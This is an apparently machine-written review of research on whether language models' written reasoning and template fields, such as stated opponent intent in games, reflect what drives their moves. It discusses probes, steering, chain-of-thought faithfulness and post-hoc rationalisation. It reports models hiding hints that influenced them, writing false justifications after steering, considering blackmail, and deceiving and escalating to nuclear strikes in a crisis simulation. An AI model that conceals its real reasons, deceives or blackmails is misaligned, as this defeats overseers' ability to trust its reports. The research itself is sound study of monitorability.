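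Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, altered the reasoning that the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote before acting in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They took the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, where the model had chosen a different action. The model then gave the action from the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

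They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the preferred action in every case where the model had given the action it eventually took a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence switched the preference in 9.6% of cases. Without any edits, the preferred action settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. A model can therefore settle early and still respond to later text. However, the added sentence named an action, which makes it more like an edit to MyAction than to OpponentIntent.

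### A Prisoner's Dilemma, sentence by sentence

The most detailed record of a model's reasoning about an opponent comes from a Columbia University study of November 2026, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and a "grim" one cooperated until the model defected once, then defected forever. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Each prompt gave the payoffs, up to ten recent rounds and a 70% chance of another round, but did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

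The researchers split the reasoning for each round into sentences. After each sentence, they ended the reasoning and asked the model either to identify which of the five strategies the opponent was following or to choose between cooperating and defecting. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The table shows these probabilities before any reasoning and after all of it. The last column gives the median point in the text at which the belief reached its final value.

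| Opponent | Correct identification | Probability of the best move | Belief settled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 | 40% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 | 88% |

The action settled much later than the belief, at a median of 98% of the way through the reasoning. For every opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. In round 14 of one game against the program that always cooperates, the model's belief that its opponent would cooperate began to rise when the model noted the opponent's near-constant cooperation, and it settled around the 34th sentence. Within about five more sentences, the model switched to defection, the most profitable reply.

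A designer who puts OpponentIntent before MyAction would hope for this order, and it is evidence against the idea that the model chose its move at the start and then wrote reasons for it. Timing alone does not show that the belief caused the action, though, because rereading the history could change the belief first and the action a little later. The result differs from the 49% in the maze partly because the studies used different definitions. Okcu and colleagues looked for the point where the top choice stopped changing, while the Columbia researchers required the probability itself to have reached its final value.

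The type of model may matter too. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, as this one was, relied heavily on their written reasoning for analytical and commonsense questions. Other reasoning models and ordinary chat models often used it to justify an answer they had already reached.

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability of the best move. The high score against the grim program is limited evidence of good play, because once the model has defected and set off the punishment, further defection is the best reply. A model can therefore score well after ruining its own chance of cooperation.

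In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier. In one such round, the probability of tit-for-tat twice rose to nearly 1 and then fell sharply. It rose again around the 50th sentence and stayed high until the 67th, when the model returned to one of its own earlier defections. By the 75th sentence it had dropped to about zero, and the probability of defecting began to rise.

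A reading that swings this much will pass through the right answer at some point in most long texts, so the 94.6% is less striking than it looks. The wrong answer was also sometimes reasonable. The model saw no more than ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and the program that always defects leave identical records. A template field filled in once, at the end, would record only the model's final belief, so a reader of OpponentIntent could not tell that the model had held the right view and dropped it.

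The researchers also deleted each sentence in turn, left the rest unchanged, and measured how much the model's word probabilities shifted in the following sentences. They treated two sentences as linked if the shift was at least eight times the average for sentences equally far apart. In the round against the constant cooperator, removing the remark about the opponent's record affected the later sentences in which the model settled on its belief. The researchers did not report whether deleting a sentence changed the model's move, which a causal test of OpponentIntent would need to measure.

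Finally, they looked for concepts the model had not written down, using a technique that estimates from the model's activations which words it is disposed to write later. In a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these readings 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In 97% of rounds, words for being a victim, such as "vulnerable" and "sucker", appeared in the readings but not in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 71% of rounds and words about reciprocity in only 2%.

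Words about punishment were more common in the readings against the random, grim and tit-for-tat programs than against the two whose behaviour never varied. This suggests the readings reflect something about the game. However, a word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates at a given point, which is a loose criterion. The researchers also did not suppress any of these concepts to see whether play changed, so a worry about being exploited is only a possible explanation for some of the defections.

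All of this reasoning was free-form, so the model could revise its view of the opponent over dozens of sentences. With a template, the model states that view once, in a set place. Earlier text can affect a later move through the same mechanism in both cases, so a required field could plausibly shape the move too, but the Columbia experiments didn't test this.

### A swap test for OpponentIntent

A direct test would change the content of OpponentIntent and keep everything before it the same. None of the studies discussed so far has done this with a template like Strat-Reasoner's. The hide-and-seek experiments with true and shuffled beliefs are similar, but they did not include paraphrased beliefs to show how much wording alone matters.

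The Kuhn poker position from earlier, in which the model holds the queen and the opponent has just bet, suits this test. Each player has already put one chip in the pot, and the bet adds another. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips if the opponent is bluffing with the jack and loses one if it has the king. If q is the probability of a bluff, calling is worth

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

which is positive when q is above one quarter. That is exactly its value against an equilibrium player, so the model has no reason to prefer either move until it forms a view of this particular opponent.

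If the model originally wrote that the opponent had a king and wanted a call, the test would use four versions of that field.

| Version | Text in OpponentIntent | Move that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | To get paid for holding the king | Fold |
| Paraphrase | To win an extra chip with the highest card | Fold |
| Contrary intent | To bluff with the jack | Call |
| Intent from another game | To see the cards without risking a bet | None |

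The last entry is text the model might have written in a different game, after the opponent checked. Strat-Reasoner's template puts a reason before the intent, so the researcher also has to replace that reason, or the contrary version will contradict itself. The model then fills in the remaining fields and gives its official move.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses similar conditions for arithmetic-like tasks: the original, an edit that changes the correct answer, and a placebo edit that preserves the meaning. The estimated gap was larger when missing answers were counted as failures to follow the edit than when they were left out, so the treatment of unusable responses needs to be fixed in advance. An odd intent could well lead to more unusable responses by making a model break the required format more often.

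The following results are invented. Each row gives the percentage of runs in which the model calls.

| Pattern | Original | Paraphrase | Contrary | Other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 80 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 20 | 22 | 80 | 78 |

Pattern A would be good evidence that the field's content influences the move. In this pattern, the model still folds when only the wording of the stated intent changes, calls when the stated intent is changed to a bluff, and is largely unaffected by an intent unrelated to the bet.

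In pattern B, the model folds regardless of what the field contains. The swap doesn't show whether the field is a post-hoc rationalisation or an accurate summary of earlier reasoning in which the model had already made its decision.

In Pattern C, the model reacts to any replacement, even one with the same meaning. A researcher who compared only the original intent with the contrary one would see calls rise from 20% to 55% and wrongly attribute the rise to the change in meaning.

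In pattern D, the original text evidently kept the model folding, because removing it in either of two ways leads to a call. But the model calls just as often when the stated intent is irrelevant as when it is a bluff, so there is no evidence that it acted on the bluff. It may call whenever it has no stated reason to fold.

With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is at most about seven percentage points. The test could therefore easily detect a gap like the one in pattern A, but it could not reliably detect a gap of ten points. The test should also include positions where the model originally wrote "bluff" and the swap changes it to a king, since Somov and colleagues found that models' responses depend on the direction of an edit.

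Asking the model afterwards whether the field affected its move can't replace removing or altering the field. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints in models' own reasoning and then asked them about their changed answers. The reasoning affected the answers, but the models tended not to disclose this.

### Where the swap can mislead

An unchanged move means little if the move is right under every belief, like the winning move in the earlier tic-tac-toe example. Similarly, in *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models and counted a case only if the inserted reasoning supported a different answer from the model's own. They found that 49.7% of outputs failed their criteria, mostly because the reasoning and answer did not fit together, and less often because the insertion had no effect. Their scoring also allows a model to reject the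 inserted reasoning if the model explains the error. A swap test needs the same allowance, since a model that writes "but a bluff is unlikely here" and folds has taken the field into account.

Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied scenarios in which models consider blackmail. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other contexts had small, unstable effects on the decision, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, with the same intended meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

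The remedy is easy to apply to templates. A researcher can have the model fill in the OpponentIntent bracket many times from the same position, then use the contrary intents it writes on its own for the swap. If it never writes one, the swap would test a situation that doesn't arise in play.

Macar and colleagues also found that deleted content often reappeared, so they kept resampling until it did not. If "the opponent has the king" is deleted from a template's OpponentIntent field, the model could restate it in MyIntent and make the same move, even though the idea influenced that move. In their study, statements about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, unlike statements of a plan. This is a reason to test MyIntent separately, since that field can contain both motives and plans.

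Editing a written step can also exaggerate its influence on the model's answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up a chain of invented facts. Changing a written step switched the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run where the step had a different result. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases. The gap was widest on the shortest chains, at about 20 points. A model can reread an altered step and follow it even if it would not normally have depended on that step. Pattern A would therefore show that the model can use OpponentIntent, but would somewhat overestimate how much it normally does.

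These two problems don't cancel out in any predictable way. Following each written step helps a model solve the lookup puzzles, while its decision about blackmail can depend on many things besides the written reasoning. Poker probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) concludes that written reasoning is weak evidence about a model's computation if changing the reasoning barely affects the answers, and that a connection between the reasoning and the computation is more plausible if the answers change reliably.

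### Reasoning before the visible fields

If the model has already written "the opponent has the king, so I should fold" in its free-form reasoning before the fields, changing OpponentIntent tests only whether the new value can overturn that conclusion.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's final answer often doesn't follow the conclusion of its written reasoning. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer matched the new one. It did in only 20% to 46% of cases on difficult science questions, depending on the model, and in 13% to 82% on simpler factual questions. Ignoring the new conclusion was sometimes sensible, because the rest of the reasoning still supported the old one.

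The models also did some reasoning in the answer stage. On the science questions, most models' answers differed about 30% of the time or more depending on whether they could write an explanation first or had to answer immediately. Fields that come after the main reasoning could have a similar effect, so a swap at that stage is still worth testing.

Further reinforcement learning seemed to make models less responsive to changes in their written reasoning. On the factual questions, one 32-billion-parameter model followed the altered conclusion in 82% of cases, and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 50%. Strat-Reasoner's training also rewards the fields themselves, so its model may behave differently.

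A more complete test would compare four conditions, with the opponent's stated intent changed in the earlier reasoning only, in the intent field only, in both, or in neither. If the move changes only when the earlier reasoning changes, the field is a summary of that reasoning. If changing the field alone changes the move, the field has some influence of its own. If the move changes only when both passages are changed, they carry the same information, and either is enough to sustain the original move.

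Removing or altering a model's earlier reasoning requires access to it, which is possible with open models such as Qwen3-4B. Han and colleagues found such edits difficult with closed models because providers often verify that nobody has altered the reasoning. When the researchers put the edited reasoning in a separate message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

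Visible fields can also leave out what the earlier reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% the model acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who reads only a game-playing model's completed fields might likewise miss the consideration that decided the move, even if the model had written it out in full in its earlier reasoning.

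## Comparing written beliefs with the model's internal state

Editing a field shows whether its text can influence the move, but not whether the text matches anything the model had worked out before writing it. To study that, researchers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and compare them with what it writes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu made the most detailed comparison of this kind for games, in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

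### Two ways to find out what a model knows

They used three models whose activations are open to inspection: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 past rounds.
- **A larger Kuhn poker.** Three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
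- **The Chameleon.** Three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

In the matrix games, the prompt gives the payoffs and the history and tells the model to answer with only the letter of its move. The researchers record the activations h at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A linear probe then computes

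Wh + b

and converts the result into probabilities, for example that the opponent will play A or B. The simulator knows the true probabilities, and training adjusts W and b until the probe's output comes as close to them as possible. The model itself doesn't change. For the matrix games, the researchers collected 4,000 games, trained the probe on 65% of them, and kept 20% for the final test.

To get the model's answer in words, they gave it the same rules and history but asked about the opponent instead of asking for a move. The model again had to answer without any reasoning.

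Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean an accurate estimate that a linear probe can read from the model's activations. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate.

### Where the probes did better

| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | The opponent's probability of each action | Probe |
| Matrix games | The equilibrium probabilities implied by the payoffs | Probe |
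| Poker | The opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Model's answer |

A trained probe for the secret word would have had to be much more complex, so the researchers instead measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own representation of each candidate word. This method involved no training on labelled games, and it did worse than the model's written answers. In the other four comparisons, the probes did better than the written answers, but they had been trained on the right answers, an advantage the model lacked when it answered in words. The secret-word result suggests that this training accounts for some of the probes' lead.

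A probe can also compute an answer that the model never computed. To check for this, the researchers trained another linear predictor on the payoffs and past moves instead of Llama's activations. It estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did. Estimating these takes little more than counting past moves, so the probe may have been counting moves stored in the activations. For the equilibrium, the predictor did no better than chance while the probe did much better, so the model must have done some of the computation itself.

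Banning reasoning also made the model's answers less accurate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, answered the same questions much more accurately in almost every case. A field filled in after long free-form reasoning, as in Strat-Reasoner, may therefore describe the opponent more accurately than these one-line answers.

In a further test with the matrix games, the researchers trained probes to predict either the truth about the opponent or the answer the model would give if asked. The model's answer was easier to predict from its activations than the truth was, even just before the model chose a move. An inaccurate report can therefore still reflect the model's internal state.

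Probes have also found similar information outside matrix games and poker. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes on multimodal models could distinguish different combinations of beliefs using the activations of single attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. Like the probes in the games, these show that the information is present but not that the model acts on it.

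### Chaining inferences

The probes did worse when the model had to combine several inferences. In these tests, the model had to work out which of two types the opponent was.

| Steps | What the prompt says about each type | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One | How often it plays A | Compare this with the opponent's past moves |
| Two | How often it plays A in red rounds and in blue rounds | Make the comparison separately for each colour |
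| Three | Its payoffs | Work out the equilibrium for each type, then compare |

Probes on the two larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time with one step and less than 65% with two. With three, accuracy levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The models' written answers also became less accurate. A more flexible probe showed the same pattern, so the decline was not just a limitation of linear probes.

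GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two steps than with one. Written reasoning seems to have let them use the extra evidence from two sets of probabilities.

The models did not always need to identify the opponent's type to play well. When the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time at three steps, and Qwen3 86%. Both did better than at one step, although the opponent's type was hardest to read from their activations at three. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen moves directly from the history and payoffs. If so, a template field for the opponent's type would contain information that the model did not need to play well.

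### One Bayesian update

A player who learns from each move should revise its belief by a definite amount. One of the prompts describes an opponent who plays A with probability 0.28 if it is type 1 and 0.63 if it is type 2. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of type 1 divided by that of type 2. After the opponent plays action a, the log-odds should change by

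log [P(a | type 1) / P(a | type 2)].

If the opponent plays A, the change is log(0.28 / 0.63) = −0.81. If it plays B, the change is log(0.72 / 0.37) = +0.67. Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to each type.

| Opponent's move | Change in log-odds | Probability of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| A | −0.81 | 31% |
| B | +0.67 | 46% |

If the model lowers its probability only to 40% after the first move, its log-odds change by log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, half the correct amount.

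The researchers compared the actual changes with the correct ones across many games. The correlation between them shows whether the changes track the evidence, and the slope shows whether they are the right size. A model that always made half the correct change would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5.

The slope for Llama's internal beliefs was close to 1 in early rounds of the matrix games but later fell below 1, so the readings increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Across the models, the correlation dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Written beliefs also followed the evidence less closely as the games went on, though the decline was slower for the two reasoning models.

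Part of the drift may come from the probes. After ten A's in a row, the odds against type 1 are more than 3,000 to 1. A probe trained to pick out the right type gains little by distinguishing 99% from 99.97%, but the difference is large on the log-odds measure. This probably doesn't explain all of the drift, because the models' verbal answers show a similar decline. In poker and The Chameleon, the "correct" change comes instead from the model's own probabilities of acting in a certain way with each card or role, so the measure tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

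If the drift is real, a model prompted to state the opponent's intent every turn may write text that lags behind the evidence late in a game. The prompt still contains the whole history, but the activations don't represent all of it equally well. After 14 rounds, a probe on Llama learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and the middle moves least easily.

### Changing the belief inside the model

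To test whether an internal belief affects the move, the researchers used steering. They took the probe's weights w for a particular belief, multiplied them by a factor α between 1 and 20, and added the result to the activations:

h′ = h + αw.

This should push the model towards the belief without changing the prompt. In poker, for instance, the researchers pushed the model towards believing that the opponent held a higher card. They then compared its action probabilities with those it gave when the opponent did hold a higher card and played accordingly.

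In the matrix games, steering moved play closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a change in a random direction. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did so around 50% of the time. The researchers conclude that internal beliefs influence the models' moves, but only weakly.

The size of that influence is hard to judge from these figures, because a tiny shift towards the target counts as much as a large one. The payoffs in the matrix games also matter. They were random numbers, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. The example prompt in the paper is one of these:

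| Model's payoff | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Model plays B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

The model should play B here even if its belief about the opponent changes completely. In games like this, a good player's original play would be almost the same as the target, so a small shift would move towards or away from the target largely by chance. Including these games pulls the overall figure towards 50%.

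Steering could also fail because the probe found a direction that predicts the opponent's behaviour but isn't the one the model relies on. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that there would still be a gap between belief and action. Every component that reads these activations begins with a linear operation, as the probe does, so the model could easily extract the same information. If it acts on a different and less accurate representation, it is failing to use information it already has.

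That is a reasonable description of wasted information, but it is less useful for judging a template. A reader of OpponentIntent wants to know what the model acted on, and the probe may recover a belief that is more accurate but did not affect the model's choice.

Okcu and colleagues found an even weaker effect in their maze, also using gpt-oss 20B. Steering the activations over roughly the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases at best. By contrast, replacing the written reasoning had usually made the model favour the action from the inserted text.

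However, the interventions were not equally strong. In one, the researchers replaced all the reasoning written up to that point. In the other, they replaced the activations for about a dozen tokens but left the original text in place, so the model could recover much of the removed information. Activation edits can work well on other tasks, and they switched more than three quarters of the answers in the lookup puzzles that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used.

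### Stating the belief in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's estimate of the opponent into the prompt and let the model choose again. This changed the action probabilities considerably, and the researchers conclude that the models respond more to a belief in the prompt than to the same belief in their activations. The two experiments use different measures, so they don't show how large the difference is.

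Part of the change came from a preference for one letter. When A was the best response to the internal belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference is for the letter itself, because the extra probability stayed with A when the researchers listed B first. An earlier version of the paper, written before that test, called it a bias towards the first action listed. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B instead.

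Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the preference for A, but neither version of the prompt consistently led to higher payoffs. This may be because the written belief weakened that preference regardless of which option was right, which would raise payoffs when B was right and lower them when A was right.

A player who always chose the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models did. But the predictor trained only on the payoffs and history estimated the opponent's behaviour almost as well as the probe, so this doesn't prove that the models held the right belief and ignored it. In games like the one in the table above, choosing A is a mistake whatever the player believes about the opponent.

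The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4 mini because the researchers used its stated beliefs instead of a probe's output. Playing the best response to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. A fairly recent model that doesn't reason at length can therefore act on its stated beliefs in very simple games, but it does so less reliably when a third action is added.

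GPT-5.4 made clearly better choices in *Beyond Successful Play* when it was given true beliefs. Written beliefs did not reliably help the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested, but those models received estimates and had to answer at once, whereas GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. Either difference could explain the different results.

### Decisions that come before the text

Several studies have looked for the final answer in the activations before or during the reasoning, mostly on tasks without an opponent.

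Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score about 0.5. On questions about social norms and historical anachronisms, every probe scored at least 0.98. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally improved the answers most, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

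Steering along the probe's direction often switched the answer, and the models then wrote reasons for the new one. In one example, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about sport. After steering, it claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence plausible. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. An invented statement about an opponent's intent would be much harder for a reader to catch than the false claim about Messi.

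Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls before any reasoning, and they also steered those decisions. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision of Qwen3-4B, the model that Strat-Reasoner trains.

| Benchmark and direction of the push | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
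| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |

Written reasoning made the model easier to steer. When a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume, the unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the steered model wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

In both studies, the push continued while the model wrote, so it affected the reasoning and the answer as well as any early leaning. The results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the decision was final before the first word. For tool calls, the early readings agreed with those at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed along the way.

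How closely a model's written reasoning matches its internal state seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models. On easy factual questions, they could use probes to read the final answer from the activations long before it was apparent from the text. On hard science questions, the models' beliefs developed as they wrote. Models backtracked almost entirely in responses where the probes also showed large shifts. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning before a model settles on an answer reflects real uncertainty, while later steps seem to have no influence on the answer.

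An immediately winning move, like the one in the tic-tac-toe example, is probably closer to an easy factual question, while a close decision in poker may be more like a hard one. This would fit the sentence-by-sentence readings in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, where the belief about the opponent usually settled before the action.

### Reading the next word by mistake

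All of these studies depend on what the probe detects. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this with puzzles in which the model's reasoning mentions several candidates. It trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer, both at the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, barely above the 19% expected from guessing.

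A high score just before an answer appears may therefore show only that the model is about to write it. In another test, with Qwen3-8B reasoning about exam questions, a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result.

A probe placed just before the OpponentIntent bracket might detect the word "bluff" because the model is about to write it, while one placed after the bracket might detect it because the model has just written it. *Why2Speak* points out that activations at the end of a model's reasoning may contain information copied from the text, so agreement with the text doesn't show that the stated reason existed earlier.

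The probes in the matrix games avoid both problems because the model wrote nothing about the opponent before its move, but the study therefore had no template field to compare with the activations. Testing a template would require a probe at the end of the prompt, before any free-form reasoning, trained to predict what the model will later write in OpponentIntent. If the probe could predict this and the game history alone could not, the model would at least have begun to form a view of the opponent's intent before describing it.

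### How a field can change what it reports

Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that writing a belief down can give it influence that it lacked. Without a template field for the belief, the model's activations may contain information about the opponent that hardly affects its move. Once the model writes that information in a field, the move may depend on it, and editing the field would then change the move. In that case, the field would accurately describe how the model decides with the template, but it would be poor evidence of how the model decides without one.

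Okcu and colleagues found some evidence that writing strengthens the link between belief and action. After the model reasoned in the maze, its actions better fitted the beliefs that a probe read from its activations, by their measure, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On positions not seen in training, the probe located the model correctly 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% after it. The model therefore seems to have made better use of its information rather than gained more.

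A stronger link between the written belief and the move doesn't help if the belief is wrong. Suppose a player earns one point for matching the opponent, who plays A 70% of the time. A model that habitually chooses A earns 0.7 points per round on average. If a field makes the model state a belief first, and it writes that the opponent plays A only 40% of the time, the best response to that belief is B, which earns 0.3. The written belief now influences the move and is consistent with it, but the model plays worse. This is a plausible risk for models that must answer without reasoning, since their stated beliefs were less accurate than the probes in four of the five comparisons.

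There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect when the model fills in the field itself. First, the researchers wrote the belief in the prompt, and a model may rely on it more than on its own words, as GPT-4 seemed to in Fan and colleagues' study. Second, models that reason at length may need a field less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its beliefs in its reasoning without being asked and showed little of the preference for one letter.

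An experiment could measure the effect directly by having a model reason freely and then play the same positions with no fields, with OpponentIntent before the move, and with OpponentIntent after it. The last version is needed because a request can change play even when the model answers it after moving, as happened with Falcon 3 3B in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only the version with the field before the move differs from the others, writing the intent has changed the decision. Yamin and colleagues avoided such effects on play by asking for beliefs in a separate context.

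Filling in the template may change a model's decisions. If researchers add the template only to find out why the model behaves as it does, they may be explaining decisions that it would not otherwise have made. This matters less when a system always fills in the template before it acts, because any influence of the fields is part of how that system works.

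## Reading intent fields in simulated crises

Researchers can also use a template to judge what kind of player a model is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He concluded from their moves and what they wrote in the template's fields that the models deceive, reason about each other's minds and have distinct strategic personalities. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* presented the simulation as a way to understand the logic of systems whose reasoning is normally hidden.

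### Three phases in every turn

Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, which runs from complete surrender (−95 points) through all-out conventional war (100) and a limited nuclear strike (450) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the points. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

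Every turn had three phases, and a program copied the text from each phase into the next.

| Phase | What the model had to write |
|---|---|
| Reflection | How credible the opponent is, how well it predicts and judges the model, how good the model's own judgement is, and how the crisis stands |
| Forecast | The opponent's next action, with reasons, a confidence level and the risk of miscalculation |
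| Decision, public part | A signal of what the model intends to do now and under stated conditions |
| Decision, private part | The actual action, a consistency statement and a rationale |

The consistency statement required a model to compare its action with its forecast. If it acted below the level it predicted for its opponent, it had to explain why this was the best strategy, and if it acted at or above that level, it had to explain why it accepted the risk. The model wrote this statement in the same response as the action, and Payne lists it after the action. If the models kept to that order, the statement could not have influenced the action, but the forecast from the earlier phase could have.

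One field, the assessed risk of miscalculation, affected the game directly. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program sometimes simulated an accident by replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk was low, medium or high. The assessment could therefore change the outcome even if the model ignored it when choosing its action.

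### Three personalities

Payne calls Claude a calculating hawk, GPT-5.2 Jekyll and Hyde, and Gemini the madman. The table shows some of the results behind these labels. The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
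| Action went above the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell below the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Mean forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

Claude usually did what it had signaled at low levels of escalation but often went further than it had signaled at nuclear levels, which Payne reads as building trust in order to exploit it. GPT-5.2 held back unless it faced a deadline, and then it escalated sharply. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had set a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could push it past. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and it was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

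The differences between the models are the strongest part of this evidence. All three filled in the same template, so the template alone can't explain why GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Gemini also described its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2.

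The change in GPT-5.2's play is visible from its actions alone. The cause is less clear, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of which threatened the state's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

### What the prompt supplies

In his introduction, Payne says that the models produce their assessments of each other "unprompted". His appendix shows that the reflection phase requires them. Let E be the appearance of a sentence about what the opponent believes, and H the hypothesis that the model would consider such beliefs without being asked. E is evidence for H only if the ratio

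P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

is above 1. When the prompt demands such a sentence, a capable model will write one in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the sentence is no evidence for H. What the sentence says can still be informative, because the template does not dictate whether the model calls its opponent honest or whether it is right.

Some of the content also came from the prompt. GPT-5.2's briefing described the rival leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures, and having a "dangerously high" risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 then described Gemini as given to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and having a dangerously high tolerance for risk, and attributed this description to the "leadership profile". Payne quotes the description but says that such characterisations "emerged organically".

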